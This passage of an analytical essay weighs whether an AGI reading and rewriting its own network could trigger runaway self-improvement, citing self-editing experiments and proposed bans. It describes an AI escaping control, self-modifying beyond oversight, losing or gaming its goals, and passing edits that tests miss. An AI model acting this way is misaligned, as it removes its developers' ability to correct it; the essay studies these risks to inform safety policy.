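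The first version was impractical for language. With about 400 million weights, it trained roughly ten times more slowly than the later version, and its perplexity was about 3.2 points higher. In *MesaNet*, von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) fixed both problems with a solver that suits modern chips and a way to forget old information. They trained models with up to a billion weights and compared them with a transformer and other designs that, like H3, carry forward a fixed amount of memory.

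| Design, one billion weights | Average perplexity | Reasoning over longer passages | Recall from the prompt | Word scrambling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 13.87 | 44.8% | 39.5% | 8.9% |
| MesaNet | 13.79 | 45.0% | 41.8% | 10.1% |
| Transformer | About the same as MesaNet | 45.5% | 52.3% | 7.0% |

Gated DeltaNet, which had the best perplexity of the older fixed-memory designs, already takes one gradient-like step for each token, so MesaNet made only a small gain by replacing that step with an exact solution. MesaNet beat the transformer at unscrambling words after seeing examples but was far worse at recalling facts from its prompt.

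It also needs more computation when it runs. The solver takes up to 30 rounds for each token, though the network did equally well when the solver stopped early, after about nine rounds on average. Von Oswald and colleagues call this extra computation the design's biggest shortcoming and note that transformers still dominate the field.

This history contains most of the steps in RicG's argument. Researchers read a learned algorithm out of a network, wrote it down, recognised a better one and used that instead. But they read the algorithm in small networks trained on artificial sequences, and they built the improved version into a new design, whose other weights had to be trained, rather than inserting it into any of those networks. The improvement also came from outside the network, since Carl Friedrich Gauss published on least squares two centuries ago and the solver dates from the 1950s.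 The same was true when ordinary arithmetic replaced the sum of cosines in modular addition.

None of the advances credited to interpretability here turned what a trained network had learned into code that performed better. The mesa-layer comes closest, but it makes explicit only how the network fits a simple model to its prompt. Training still determines what the network fits and everything it has learned about language.

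## Whether the gains would compound

An AGI that converted part of itself into better code would have improved itself once. For this to lead to foom, each improvement would have to make another possible, without the gains dying away. The mesa-layer shows that this doesn't happen automatically, since it didn't help its designers find the next improvement.

### Putting numbers on *k*

Here, *k* is the size of the next improvement that each improvement makes possible. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) illustrates *k* with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. He calls the outcome a fizzle if *k* is below 1, combustion if slightly above 1, and an explosion if far above 1.

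Successive gains multiply, so they are easiest to compare on a logarithmic scale, where a fourfold gain counts as twice a twofold gain. Suppose the first conversion makes an AGI 4/3 times as capable. If *k* is 0.5, each later gain is half as large on this scale as the one before. The second gain therefore multiplies capability by √(4/3), an increase of about 15 per cent, and the third adds about 7 per cent. Together, the gains multiply the AGI's capability by (4/3)^(1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …), which is (4/3)², or about 1.78. For any *k* below 1, the total approaches (4/3)^(1/(1 − *k*)).

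| *k* | Total after 5 gains | Total after 20 gains | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.75 times | 1.78 times | 1.78 times |
| 0.9 | 3.2 times | 12.5 times | 17.8 times |
| 1 | 4.2 times | 315 times | None |
| 1.1 | 5.8 times | 14 million times | None |

After five gains, it would be hard to tell a *k* of 0.9 from a *k* of 1.1 with current rough measures of capability. In practice, *k* would also change from one round to the next. Yudkowsky thought nobody understood the possible algorithms for thinking well enough to calculate *k*.

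### What would determine *k* for conversion

An optimising compiler translates a program into machine instructions and makes the result run faster. Yudkowsky points out that running such a compiler on itself repeatedly cannot start runaway self-improvement. The first run produces a faster compiler, but that compiler makes the same improvements as the original, only sooner, so the second run produces the same program as the first.

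If the new code did exactly what the network had done, conversion could make the AGI faster but wouldn't give it better ideas about how to interpret the rest of its network. It would finish that work sooner, but the extra speed would help only if the AGI could already have found further improvements with more time. To raise *k*, conversion must improve the abilities that the AGI uses to interpret networks and design algorithms, such as judging which experiment to run or which explanation to trust. Converting arithmetic, the easiest part, would hardly improve those abilities.

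*k* also depends on how much of its computation the AGI can still convert to code after each round. It would probably start with the parts that are easy to convert and bring large gains, leaving harder and less rewarding ones for later. If it could only ever convert 60 per cent, the other 40 per cent would keep the total speed-up below 2.5 times, however many rounds it completed. It could also improve code from earlier rounds, but some of that code would soon be close to its limit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of low-level code that runs at 50 per cent efficiency, which can become at most twice as fast.

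In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) describes this with a modern counterpart of *k*. He divides the strength of the feedback, meaning how much each gain in capability raises the productivity of later research, by the rate at which further progress gets harder. In one version of his model, capability starts at 0 and can't exceed 1, and at capability *x* the difficulty rises at a rate of 2/(1 − *x*). If feedback strength stays at 5, the ratio falls from 2.5 at the start to 1 at a capability of 0.6 and 0.5 at 0.8. Self-improvement therefore speeds up at first, then fades well before capability reaches its ceiling.

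Burtsev adds that a scientific breakthrough could raise the ceiling and start another period of acceleration. RicG already assumes a high ceiling, but a high ceiling doesn't help an AGI that has run out of parts it knows how to convert.

### How long each round would take

The Chicago reactor also shows that the speed of growth depends on delays as well as *k*. Its *k* was 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. Neutrons set off further fissions, and growth was this slow because it depended on the 0.6 per cent of them that emerge after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same *k*, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

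*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) applies this idea to AI and calls the length of a round the "generation time". A new generation of chip-making machinery can take decades to develop, while a better training process takes months. An AI can redesign its scaffold, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools, in seconds.

If a round consists only of thinking, a faster AGI finishes it sooner. Suppose the first round takes four weeks and every round makes the AGI 4/3 times as fast. The second round takes three weeks, the third takes 2.25, and infinitely many rounds would fit into 16 weeks. Ray Solomonoff described a similar process for computer chips in 1985. Infinitely many rounds can fit into a finite time only if *k* is at least 1. If *k* is 0.5, the AGI never becomes more than 1.78 times as fast, so no round takes less than about 2.25 weeks.

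*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* considers it highly unlikely that rounds of self-improvement could become arbitrarily short, and concludes that growth would not approach infinity at a fixed date. But a minimum length for each round doesn't rule out foom if the gains stay large. An AGI that took a week over every round, and became a third more capable each time, would be about three million times as capable after a year.

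Each round also includes testing. If the new code should do exactly what the network did, the AGI can compare their outputs. If the code should do better, the AGI has to measure how much better. To tell a success rate of 51 per cent from one of 50 per cent by the usual statistical standards, it would need about 39,000 separate tasks for each version. Detecting half that difference would take four times as many tasks, so each gain takes more computing power to confirm as the gains shrink.

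Mathematical proof could replace some of this testing. More than 20 years ago, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a machine that would change its own code only after proving that the change would make it more intelligent (Schlak, 2026, *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?*). Such proofs turned out to be extremely hard to construct. Explicit code makes proof possible for narrow tasks, such as adding binary numbers, but nobody can define "better at research" precisely enough to prove that a change achieves it.

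Each improvement also has to save more than was spent on it. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an essay written when GPT-4 was a leading model, gives the example of a manufacturer that spends $5 million to make a $10-million-a-year process 3 per cent more efficient. This saves $300,000 a year, so the company needs more than 16 years to recover the money. If an AGI spends 1,000 hours of computing on a conversion that reduces the computing it needs to run by 1 per cent, a single copy has to run for over 11 years to recover those hours, but 100,000 copies could recover them in one hour. Small gains are therefore much more useful to a widely deployed AGI than to a single copy on limited hardware.

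### Learning and running

Seth Herd argued that converting networks into algorithms would make them run better but destroy their ability to keep learning, which he thought was at least as important as speed. He made an exception for arithmetic, because people already know exactly how it works and have nothing more to learn about it. But he said that solving new and important problems depends heavily on learning. RicG replied that the post was about the learned algorithm, not the learning algorithm.

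That distinction answers part of the objection. The weights of a typical language model don't change while it answers questions, so replacing some of them with code doesn't reduce its ability to learn at that point. But the code causes a problem when the AGI needs to learn something new. Gradient descent adjusts a number based on how the error changes when that number changes slightly. Suppose the new code contains the rule "brake if the obstacle is less than 5 metres away", and the obstacle is 3 metres away. Changing the 5 to 5.01 makes no difference to the result, so gradient descent provides no information about whether 5 is a good choice. It also can't improve the earlier layers that estimated the distance, because a slightly different estimate wouldn't change the result.

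The AGI could keep its original network, train that, and convert it again, but each round of learning would then include the training that RicG wanted to avoid. Or it could read about something new and edit its own code, as a programmer does. This is easy for a fact, which may need only a new row in a table, but much harder for a skill such as recognising handwriting or evaluating chess positions. Stockfish's developers still train new networks to evaluate positions.

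RicG also pointed out that people designed gradient descent, and asked whether it was the best way to learn. A better learning method could compound strongly, because it would make all later learning more effective. But the learning method is in the training code, which people wrote and an AI can read without interpretability. The exception is any method that a network develops for learning from its prompt, which would be hidden in the weights.

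### What avoiding a training run would save

*Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, examines the view RicG mainly argues against, that expensive training rules out foom. It considers a future in which AI does all AI research. Its central estimate is that, without retraining, software efficiency would have to double about five times before the pace of progress doubled. Retraining raises this to six, because developers have to use one doubling to halve training time instead of making the model more capable. Progress would still accelerate, but the acceleration would take about 20 per cent longer.

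This estimate assumes that training runs gradually shorten as research speeds up. Forethought also ran a simple simulation in which the first training run took 100 days. Simulated capability reached infinity in about 16 months with retraining and five months without. Nobody expects infinite capability in reality, but the times give a rough comparison. Forethought presents all these figures as tentative.

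Avoiding retraining could therefore make self-improvement several times faster, but on this analysis it wouldn't cause foom if progress would otherwise have petered out. If that is right, the cost of training is not a strong objection to foom, and people don't need RicG's scenario to answer it.

An AGI that avoided training runs would still need a lot of computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, while experiments used the rest. Researchers need experiments because they can't predict which ideas will work. An AGI might predict better and run fewer experiments, but it couldn't discover everything by studying its own weights. For example, it might devise several new planning methods and have to try each one on real problems to see which works best.

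Better algorithms may also need more computing power before they help much. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that past algorithmic improvements had helped large models more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals computing power multiplied by the smaller of computing power and algorithm quality. If computing power is 10, raising quality from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further does nothing until the AI has more computing power. Algorithmic foom is especially vulnerable to this limit because, by definition, it happens without new hardware.

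Forethought is more optimistic about what software can do alone. Its paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates AI progress with computing power held constant, and finds that progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast, and might be more than ten times as fast. It rules out a factor of 30 without a major change of paradigm. RicG would presumably count a move from trained networks to designed code as such a change. Forethought has also considered whether shortages of training data could stop progress from accelerating, and doubts that they would.

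### Improving code that people can already read

An AI can improve much of the software it depends on without interpreting a network, because people wrote the programs that train and run networks in ordinary code. One way to do this is to search for better versions of that code. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, is a system of this kind:

1. A language model proposes changes to a program.
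2. The system runs each new version and scores it automatically, for example by its speed.
3. It keeps the best versions and uses them as starting points for more proposals.

The search needs a reliable way to score each version, but it doesn't need to explain why a version works. It therefore works best where testing is quick and takes few resources. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI may help more with running models efficiently than with designing new architectures, because confirming that an architecture is better takes much longer.

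Such gains can come quickly and then stop, because the steps that AI can't improve limit the total saving, as the neural parts of a grey box do. Schlak reports that AI systems have sped up snippets of training code, but that no AI can yet create a complete, improved copy of itself.

The other main alternative is to automate ordinary AI research, including choosing ideas, running experiments and training the next model. This is the broadest way for AI to improve itself, because it can include both code search and interpretability.

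| Route | What the AI needs to understand | Whether it needs new training runs | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converting its own network | The algorithms the network has learned | No, unless it has to learn new skills | How much it can convert |
| Searching for better code | How to write plausible changes | Not for faster running; yes for better training | How much room the code has to improve |
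| Automating AI research | What human researchers understand | Usually | Experiments and checking the results |

Automation has gone furthest in programming. Anthropic says its developers use AI to write more than 80 per cent of their code, but according to Schlak they still check it line by line. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions made by people and by Claude. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the people 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for the 2025 models.

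Zitong Yang, whose Stanford doctoral thesis was on self-improving AI, told Schlak that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve. He sees verification as the main gap, because an AI that can't tell whether its result is good may not get past the first round of improvement. RicG's AGI would have the same problem, except where it could prove that its code was correct.

The computer scientist Jeff Clune thinks that solutions to all the obstacles exist and only need refining. In July 2026 he put the chance of a self-improving AI at about 10 per cent within two years and 50 per cent within five. He has a financial interest in the idea, having co-founded a company that has raised more than $650 million to build such a system. In May 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI able to build its own successor unaided would exist by the end of 2028. Neither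 forecast is about *k*, because each improvement could still be harder than the last even if an AI did all the work of building its successor.

### Whether today's feedback sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues worked out how strong the feedback in AI research would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without more people or computing power. They multiply three numbers:

- **Return on research.** In the data they use, research effort and the efficiency of algorithms both roughly tripled each year, so they set this number at 1.
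- **Effect on capability.** They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. The score rises by about 6.5 points each time algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient.
- **Effect on the next round of research.** This is how much each extra point on the index raises research productivity.

The product exceeds 1 only if each point raises research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research more than 15 per cent more productive.

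Nobody has measured the third number directly, so Cunningham and colleagues estimated it from reports by Anthropic's staff. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain from using Claude, and Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That works out to a productivity gain of about 9 per cent per point, compounded. The product of the three numbers is then about 0.56. Because this is below 1, progress in their model continues but slows down unless people add more resources.

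The estimate is probably too high for the period it covers. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and research depends on more than people's own work. In a survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would be only about 4 per cent per point. Engineers would have needed a roughly tenfold gain to reach the threshold.

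But the 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and the effect of each point seems to be growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues therefore don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their calculation also omits a slower loop in which revenue from AI pays for more chips.

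Fast progress alone wouldn't show whether the gains were compounding. In Burtsev's model, more people and chips speed up progress without changing whether gains reinforce one another. The feedback could also cross the threshold for compounding some time before anyone noticed the acceleration.

These figures cover AI's whole contribution to research, and none of them measures interpretability's share separately. There is no sign that AI systems converting their own networks have contributed to the total.

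### The simplest route, the fastest, or one of several

RicG's route would be simplest for an AGI without a data centre or new training data, such as a stolen copy running on a few machines. It couldn't train a successor, but it would have its own weights and the hardware it ran on. In most other situations, an AI could take the easier option of improving its training program. If it could recover and redesign the algorithms behind its own intelligence, it could surely improve a program that people had written to be readable. Even the stolen copy could start by improving its scaffold and the code that runs its network.

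The case for calling it the fastest is better. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that very short rounds probably run out of gains soon because they leave the model unchanged. An AI can redesign its scaffold in seconds, but the same model then has to do the next redesign. Rounds that change the model usually take months of training. Conversion could in principle avoid both problems by changing the model within hours or days. If a large part of an AGI's thinking could become better code, this route might be faster than any other. But a fast first round is of little use if no others follow, and nobody has yet shown that conversion can do this for a large model.

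The evidence better fits a smaller role for interpretability, close to the one Herd expected, as one of several things that speed up AI research. Interpretability has already inspired some new architectures, and it could help with verification by showing researchers or an AI why a change worked.

Even a small contribution from interpretability could matter a great deal, depending mainly on how close the rest of AI research already was to sustaining itself. In the model that Cunningham and colleagues use, the strengths of separate feedback loops add up. Suppose interpretability adds 0.05 to *k*, and the first gain is again 4/3. If the other loops give a *k* of 0.5, interpretability raises the total gain from 1.78 times to 1.90 times. If they already give 0.9, it raises the total gain from 17.8 times to about 315 times.

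## The danger claimed and the restrictions proposed

The last premise of RicG's argument, danger, is that an AI would not stay aligned after the rewrite. *AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide* bases this on the idea that capabilities generalise further than alignment. The AI may want the same things as before, but its new abilities give it options that its training never covered. For example, developers might train an AI to keep a shop's complaints low at a time when it can do so only by sending better goods. After a rewrite, it may be clever enough to pursue the same aim by talking customers out of complaining, which the developers did not intend.

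A rewrite could also change the system's aim, if the new code left out something the old network did. RicG thinks a system that edits its own code can guard against this better than one that trains a successor, and so would have less reason to be cautious. But this advantage would help an aligned AI keep its aim as much as it would help a misaligned one.

### Whether an AI's aims would survive

Seth Herd thought that an aligned AI would probably stay aligned because of reflective stability, the tendency of a system with goals to keep them when it changes itself. Such a system judges new versions of itself by its current goals. If its goal is to cure diseases, it will expect a version with a different goal to cure fewer of them, and will reject that version. On this view, algorithmic foom would just produce a benevolent superintelligence sooner.

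This gives the AI a motive to preserve its goals, but not necessarily the ability. Suppose it refuses one request in 10,000 because the request is harmful. New code that never refused anything would agree with the old network on 99.99 per cent of requests. If the AI compared the two on 10,000 random requests, there would be a 37 per cent chance that none was harmful, in which case it would find no difference. It could test harmful requests on purpose, but only the kinds it thought of. And if the AI wasn't fully aligned to begin with, reflective stability would lead it to preserve its faults too.

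It may also be unclear what the AI should preserve. The commenter red75prime suggested that interpretability could reveal undesirable goals as they formed, since even GPT-4 can read a description of a goal and judge whether people would approve of it. RicG's view that a network's goals aren't written down inside it counts against this suggestion. red75prime agreed that a system can do something consistently without representing it as a goal, as a bacterium divides without containing an instruction to multiply, but suspected that a system couldn't pursue a goal whatever the obstacles unless it represented that goal somewhere. Another commenter thought that a process like evolution could easily produce a system that repeats whatever has worked before, but would have much more difficulty producing one that compares many plans and picks the best.

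If RicG is right about goals, a system that rewrites itself could destroy its own good behaviour by accident. For example, a delivery robot might slow down near doors because its training penalised collisions. If nothing in its network represents concern for people, it might remove that behaviour to save time when it rewrites its route planner.

But RicG's view of goals undermines RicG's answer to the problem of untrustworthy successors. An AI can't check that new code contains its goals if those goals aren't written anywhere, so a cautious AI would have nearly as much reason to avoid rewriting itself as to avoid training a successor. If red75prime is right instead, the AI could carry its goals over to the new code, and people could look for those goals too.

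### Whether people could check the result

Programs may be easier for people to check than networks, in which case converting networks into programs would make AI safer. In *Recursive Self-Editing*, Zhang and Li (2026) had a language model repeatedly edit its own weights by writing short programs. They stored each accepted program with the changes it made, so that a person could audit or undo it.

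However, someone can understand an edit without knowing what its effects will be. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment in which a model's most successful edit added 0.5 to one setting in every layer of a certain type. The edit takes one line to describe, but it affects how the model processes every text, and nobody could list the consequences from that line.

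*Barriers to Mechanistic Interpretability for AGI Safety* argues that people would also need to understand an AGI's surroundings, because it would learn as it worked and move much of its thinking into them. Even if a planner's code were perfectly clear, the planner's next action might depend on thousands of notes it had written to itself.

RicG considers readable systems that people did not design among the most dangerous kinds of AI, because the AI can read them too. RicG hopes for a "sweet spot" at which interpretability is good enough to expose deceit but not good enough for an AI to rewrite itself. Nobody knows whether this sweet spot exists, but it may, because finding a direction in a model's activations that signals deceit takes far less understanding than replacing a planner with code.

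### How much danger this route adds

Herd considered this a minor concern, partly because an unaligned AGI that was already more capable than people might escape control without improving itself. He also argued that if it did improve itself, the outcome would be equally bad whichever method it used. He suggested that RicG write about added danger instead of suicide. RicG admitted exaggerating but maintained that a path to foom would be suicidal without alignment.

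Another commenter asked why an AGI that turned itself into readable code would be more dangerous than any other self-improving AGI. If ruthlessly maximising some goal were the best way to behave, the AGI could presumably do that while still a neural network. RicG replied that the post was meant to point out a route that people had overlooked.

Herd's argument is convincing for an AGI that is already beyond control, but less so for one that is slightly misaligned and still too weak to escape. Its developers might have months to notice and correct the fault if the AGI could improve only through training runs, and perhaps days if it could rewrite itself. The extra danger therefore depends on how quickly conversion could work, which is the least certain part of the scenario.

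### Forbidding a model to examine itself

RicG mainly proposes making it illegal for laboratories to let an AGI look at its own weights or those of any copy. Adopting this rule would not require solving a technical problem first. RicG also wants developers to train AGIs not to extend their own abilities, because an AGI unaware of the danger might study itself in good faith.

As RicG acknowledges, the ban depends on the AI being aligned to some degree. Only good security, such as keeping the weights on machines the AI can't reach, would stop a determined AI from reading them.

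It is also hard to decide which networks the ban should cover. If it covered only exact copies, a developer could evade it by changing a single weight. It would also leave out close relatives, even though Llama-3-8B described the features of its successor, Llama-3.1-8B, about as well as the successor itself did. If it covered relatives too, it might outlaw experiments like the one in which OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain GPT-2. It would certainly prevent a laboratory from training a copy of a model to explain the original, even if only people saw the explanations.

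A narrower rule could restrict who receives the findings, since that is the main difference between self-interpretation and interpretation by outside tools. A laboratory could let a copy of the model analyse the weights, send the results only to staff, and give the model no way to change the file it runs from. This would permit most safety research while blocking the fast loop that RicG fears. The laboratory would still have to keep the findings out of shared databases and later training data.

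Any of these rules would be easier to enforce for models whose weights a company keeps private. When developers publish the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can let the model examine them. Fan and colleagues did this with Qwen3.5, a family of published models from Alibaba. They gave each model its own weights, its graded answers to maths problems, and a Python session with all training tools disabled. The model could write new weights and test them by running itself on batches of problems up to 20 times.

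In a second task, each model received a copy of itself in which the researchers had overwritten eight rows of one matrix with noise. They told the model only that some values were corrupt.

| Size of model (weights) | Accuracy after editing itself | Accuracy of the damaged copy after repair |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | Made no edit | Made no edit |
| 4 billion | Withdrew its edits after they cut its accuracy to zero | 0% |
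| 9 billion | Fell from 47.5% to 0% | 0% |
| 27 billion | Rose from 57.2% to 63.8% in the best of eight sessions | 33.0%, compared with 58.5% before the damage |

The 4- and 9-billion-parameter models added random noise to their weights. The largest model compared its activations on answers it finished with those on answers that ran to the length limit, and it dropped edits that did badly in its tests. Even so, it submitted an edit in only three of the eight sessions. To repair the damaged copy, it searched for unusually large weights, found one 1,397 times the typical size in its matrix, and capped the extreme values there. That change alone would have restored accuracy to 55.0 per cent, but the model also capped values in 19 undamaged matrices, which did harm.

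Fan and colleagues describe a model that keeps improving, but The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) notes that each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another. The newspaper also found no independent replication.

Zhang and Li let each edited version of Qwen3.8-27B write the next edit. In each generation, the model wrote eight candidate edits, and the researchers' software kept the one that most improved its score on 500 hidden maths problems. The score rose by 1.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.7 and 0 percentage points over five generations, with no sign that each gain made the next one larger. On a separate set of problems, the final model gave 29 more correct answers out of 2,000 than the original.

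Neither experiment converted part of a network into explicit code, and a model correcting its own rambling is far less than an AGI redesigning its own thinking. But both satisfied the access premise with modest equipment. Fan and colleagues' best sessions took a few hours on a single graphics chip, and Zhang and Li used eight chips. A ban that applied only to laboratories would not stop a small group from doing the same, unless governments also restricted the publication of weights. Such a ban might still delay RicG's scenario if only the most capable closed models could carry it out.

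### Leaving interpretability to narrow tools

RicG did not object to narrow tools that help people with interpretability, and regretted that OpenAI had used GPT-4 for its neuron experiment instead of something more specialised. Narrow tools such as probes and sparse autoencoders can't decide to rewrite anything. *The risk reward tradeoff of interpretability research* likewise argues that making AI interpretable to people is much safer than making it interpretable to other AI. It also argues that studying an AI's values is safer than studying its plans, because an AI could use an analysis of its plans to plan better.

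Narrow tools are safe only while people use them, and an AGI could use them on itself. GPT-6 Astra found copying heads with a few matrix multiplications in Python, which is about as narrow as a tool can be. A restriction to narrow tools therefore also needs a ban on access.

It would also slow safety research, because general-purpose models can do some of the inspection that people have no time for. A laboratory that gave them up would understand its models less well, at least until it hired many more people.

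### Keeping people in the loop

The gears to ascension, the reader who had worried about the first version of RicG's post, argued that the more interpretability involves people, the more of its intended benefits it brings, and that the real mistake would be letting the process run by itself. RicG agreed that people should be involved but doubted that they could keep up with algorithmic foom.

Human review would slow each round, but large gains could still add up to foom even with a week between rounds. Reviewers would protect people only if they could recognise a dangerous change and were willing to reject it, even when a competitor might accept a similar one.

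Current experiments rely more on automatic tests than on reviewers. Zhang and Li's system makes it harder for the model to cheat by never letting it judge its own work and by hiding the problems that decide whether an edit is accepted. But the system adopts the best edit without waiting for a person, who can only audit it afterwards, and the hidden problems test only maths, so an edit that made the model better at maths but less honest would pass.

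According to a Rio Times article produced by an automated newsroom, Fan and colleagues want a person to confirm each new version that a model makes of itself, after tests of safety as well as ability. Their own experiments measured only whether the model finished its answers and whether those answers were correct. The experiments therefore don't provide the kind of evidence that the claim of danger needs, which is whether the edits changed how the model responds to harmful requests.

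Barez (2026), in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, proposes letting subject-matter experts question and correct models. A doctor, for example, could ask why a model gave some medical advice, receive an explanation in medical terms, and tell the system what to correct, without knowing how neural networks work. Many more people could then check models. However, they would depend on the system both to explain the fault and to fix it, so they would need an independent way to check both the explanation and the fix.

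### Keeping the research private

RicG wanted researchers to take interpretability "underground" once it began to explain how AI systems think, an idea that came from Nate Soares. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Soares suggested a network of researchers from different organisations who would share their findings and promise not to use them to advance capability. In 2023 he did not think the field was close to dangerous findings, and he worried that secrecy would hinder its growth. He also thought it much more important to stop people publishing research aimed directly at capability. But he expected interpretability to produce serious improvements in capability before people had learned enough from it to make AI safe.

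Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, recommend deciding case by case. Researchers could first share a risky finding with a few trusted people in a private document, and publish safer work widely. Another example of a known kind of circuit carries very little risk, but a breakthrough on superposition might make transformers much more efficient to run. They warn that publishing several minor results without harm is weak evidence about the effects of publishing a major one.

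The same understanding tends to help both safety and capability. One researcher whom Hobbhahn and Chan consulted thought that proper alignment would probably require people to understand language models well enough to write one roughly as good as GPT-2 by hand, in ordinary code. He expected such a complete conversion to carry a high risk of massive gains in capability. If he is right, the research would become too dangerous to publish at about the time safety researchers most needed it.

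A commenter under Soares's post expected progress in interpretability to come from software that thousands of people use, complain about and gradually improve, as happened with the standard tools for training networks. The commenter argued that people underestimate the harm of secrecy because they imagine that one great insight will solve interpretability, and a small group could keep such an insight to itself without losing much. With widely used software, AI might be six months more advanced after five years than without it, but everyone could inspect their own models. The commenter preferred that to slower progress without the tools.

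Neel Nanda also told Hobbhahn and Chan that he was "pretty opposed to secrecy", since the field was not yet good at interpretability and needed to grow. He and Stephen Casper, another researcher they consulted, thought that if a project would be too harmful to publish, it was usually better to work on something else. One commenter feared that if cautious researchers stopped sharing their work, the people who saw no danger would develop AI fastest.

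So far there is little to justify general secrecy. H3 and Hyena drew on published research about induction heads, but neither replaced the transformer. Publication could still matter to RicG's scenario because later models can learn from published interpretability research, and Hobbhahn and Chan doubted that any filter would keep all of it from them. If someone published a practical way to convert large networks into code, every later model might learn it, and any with access to its own weights could try it. That is a good reason to keep such a method private, but not to withhold ordinary findings about circuits.
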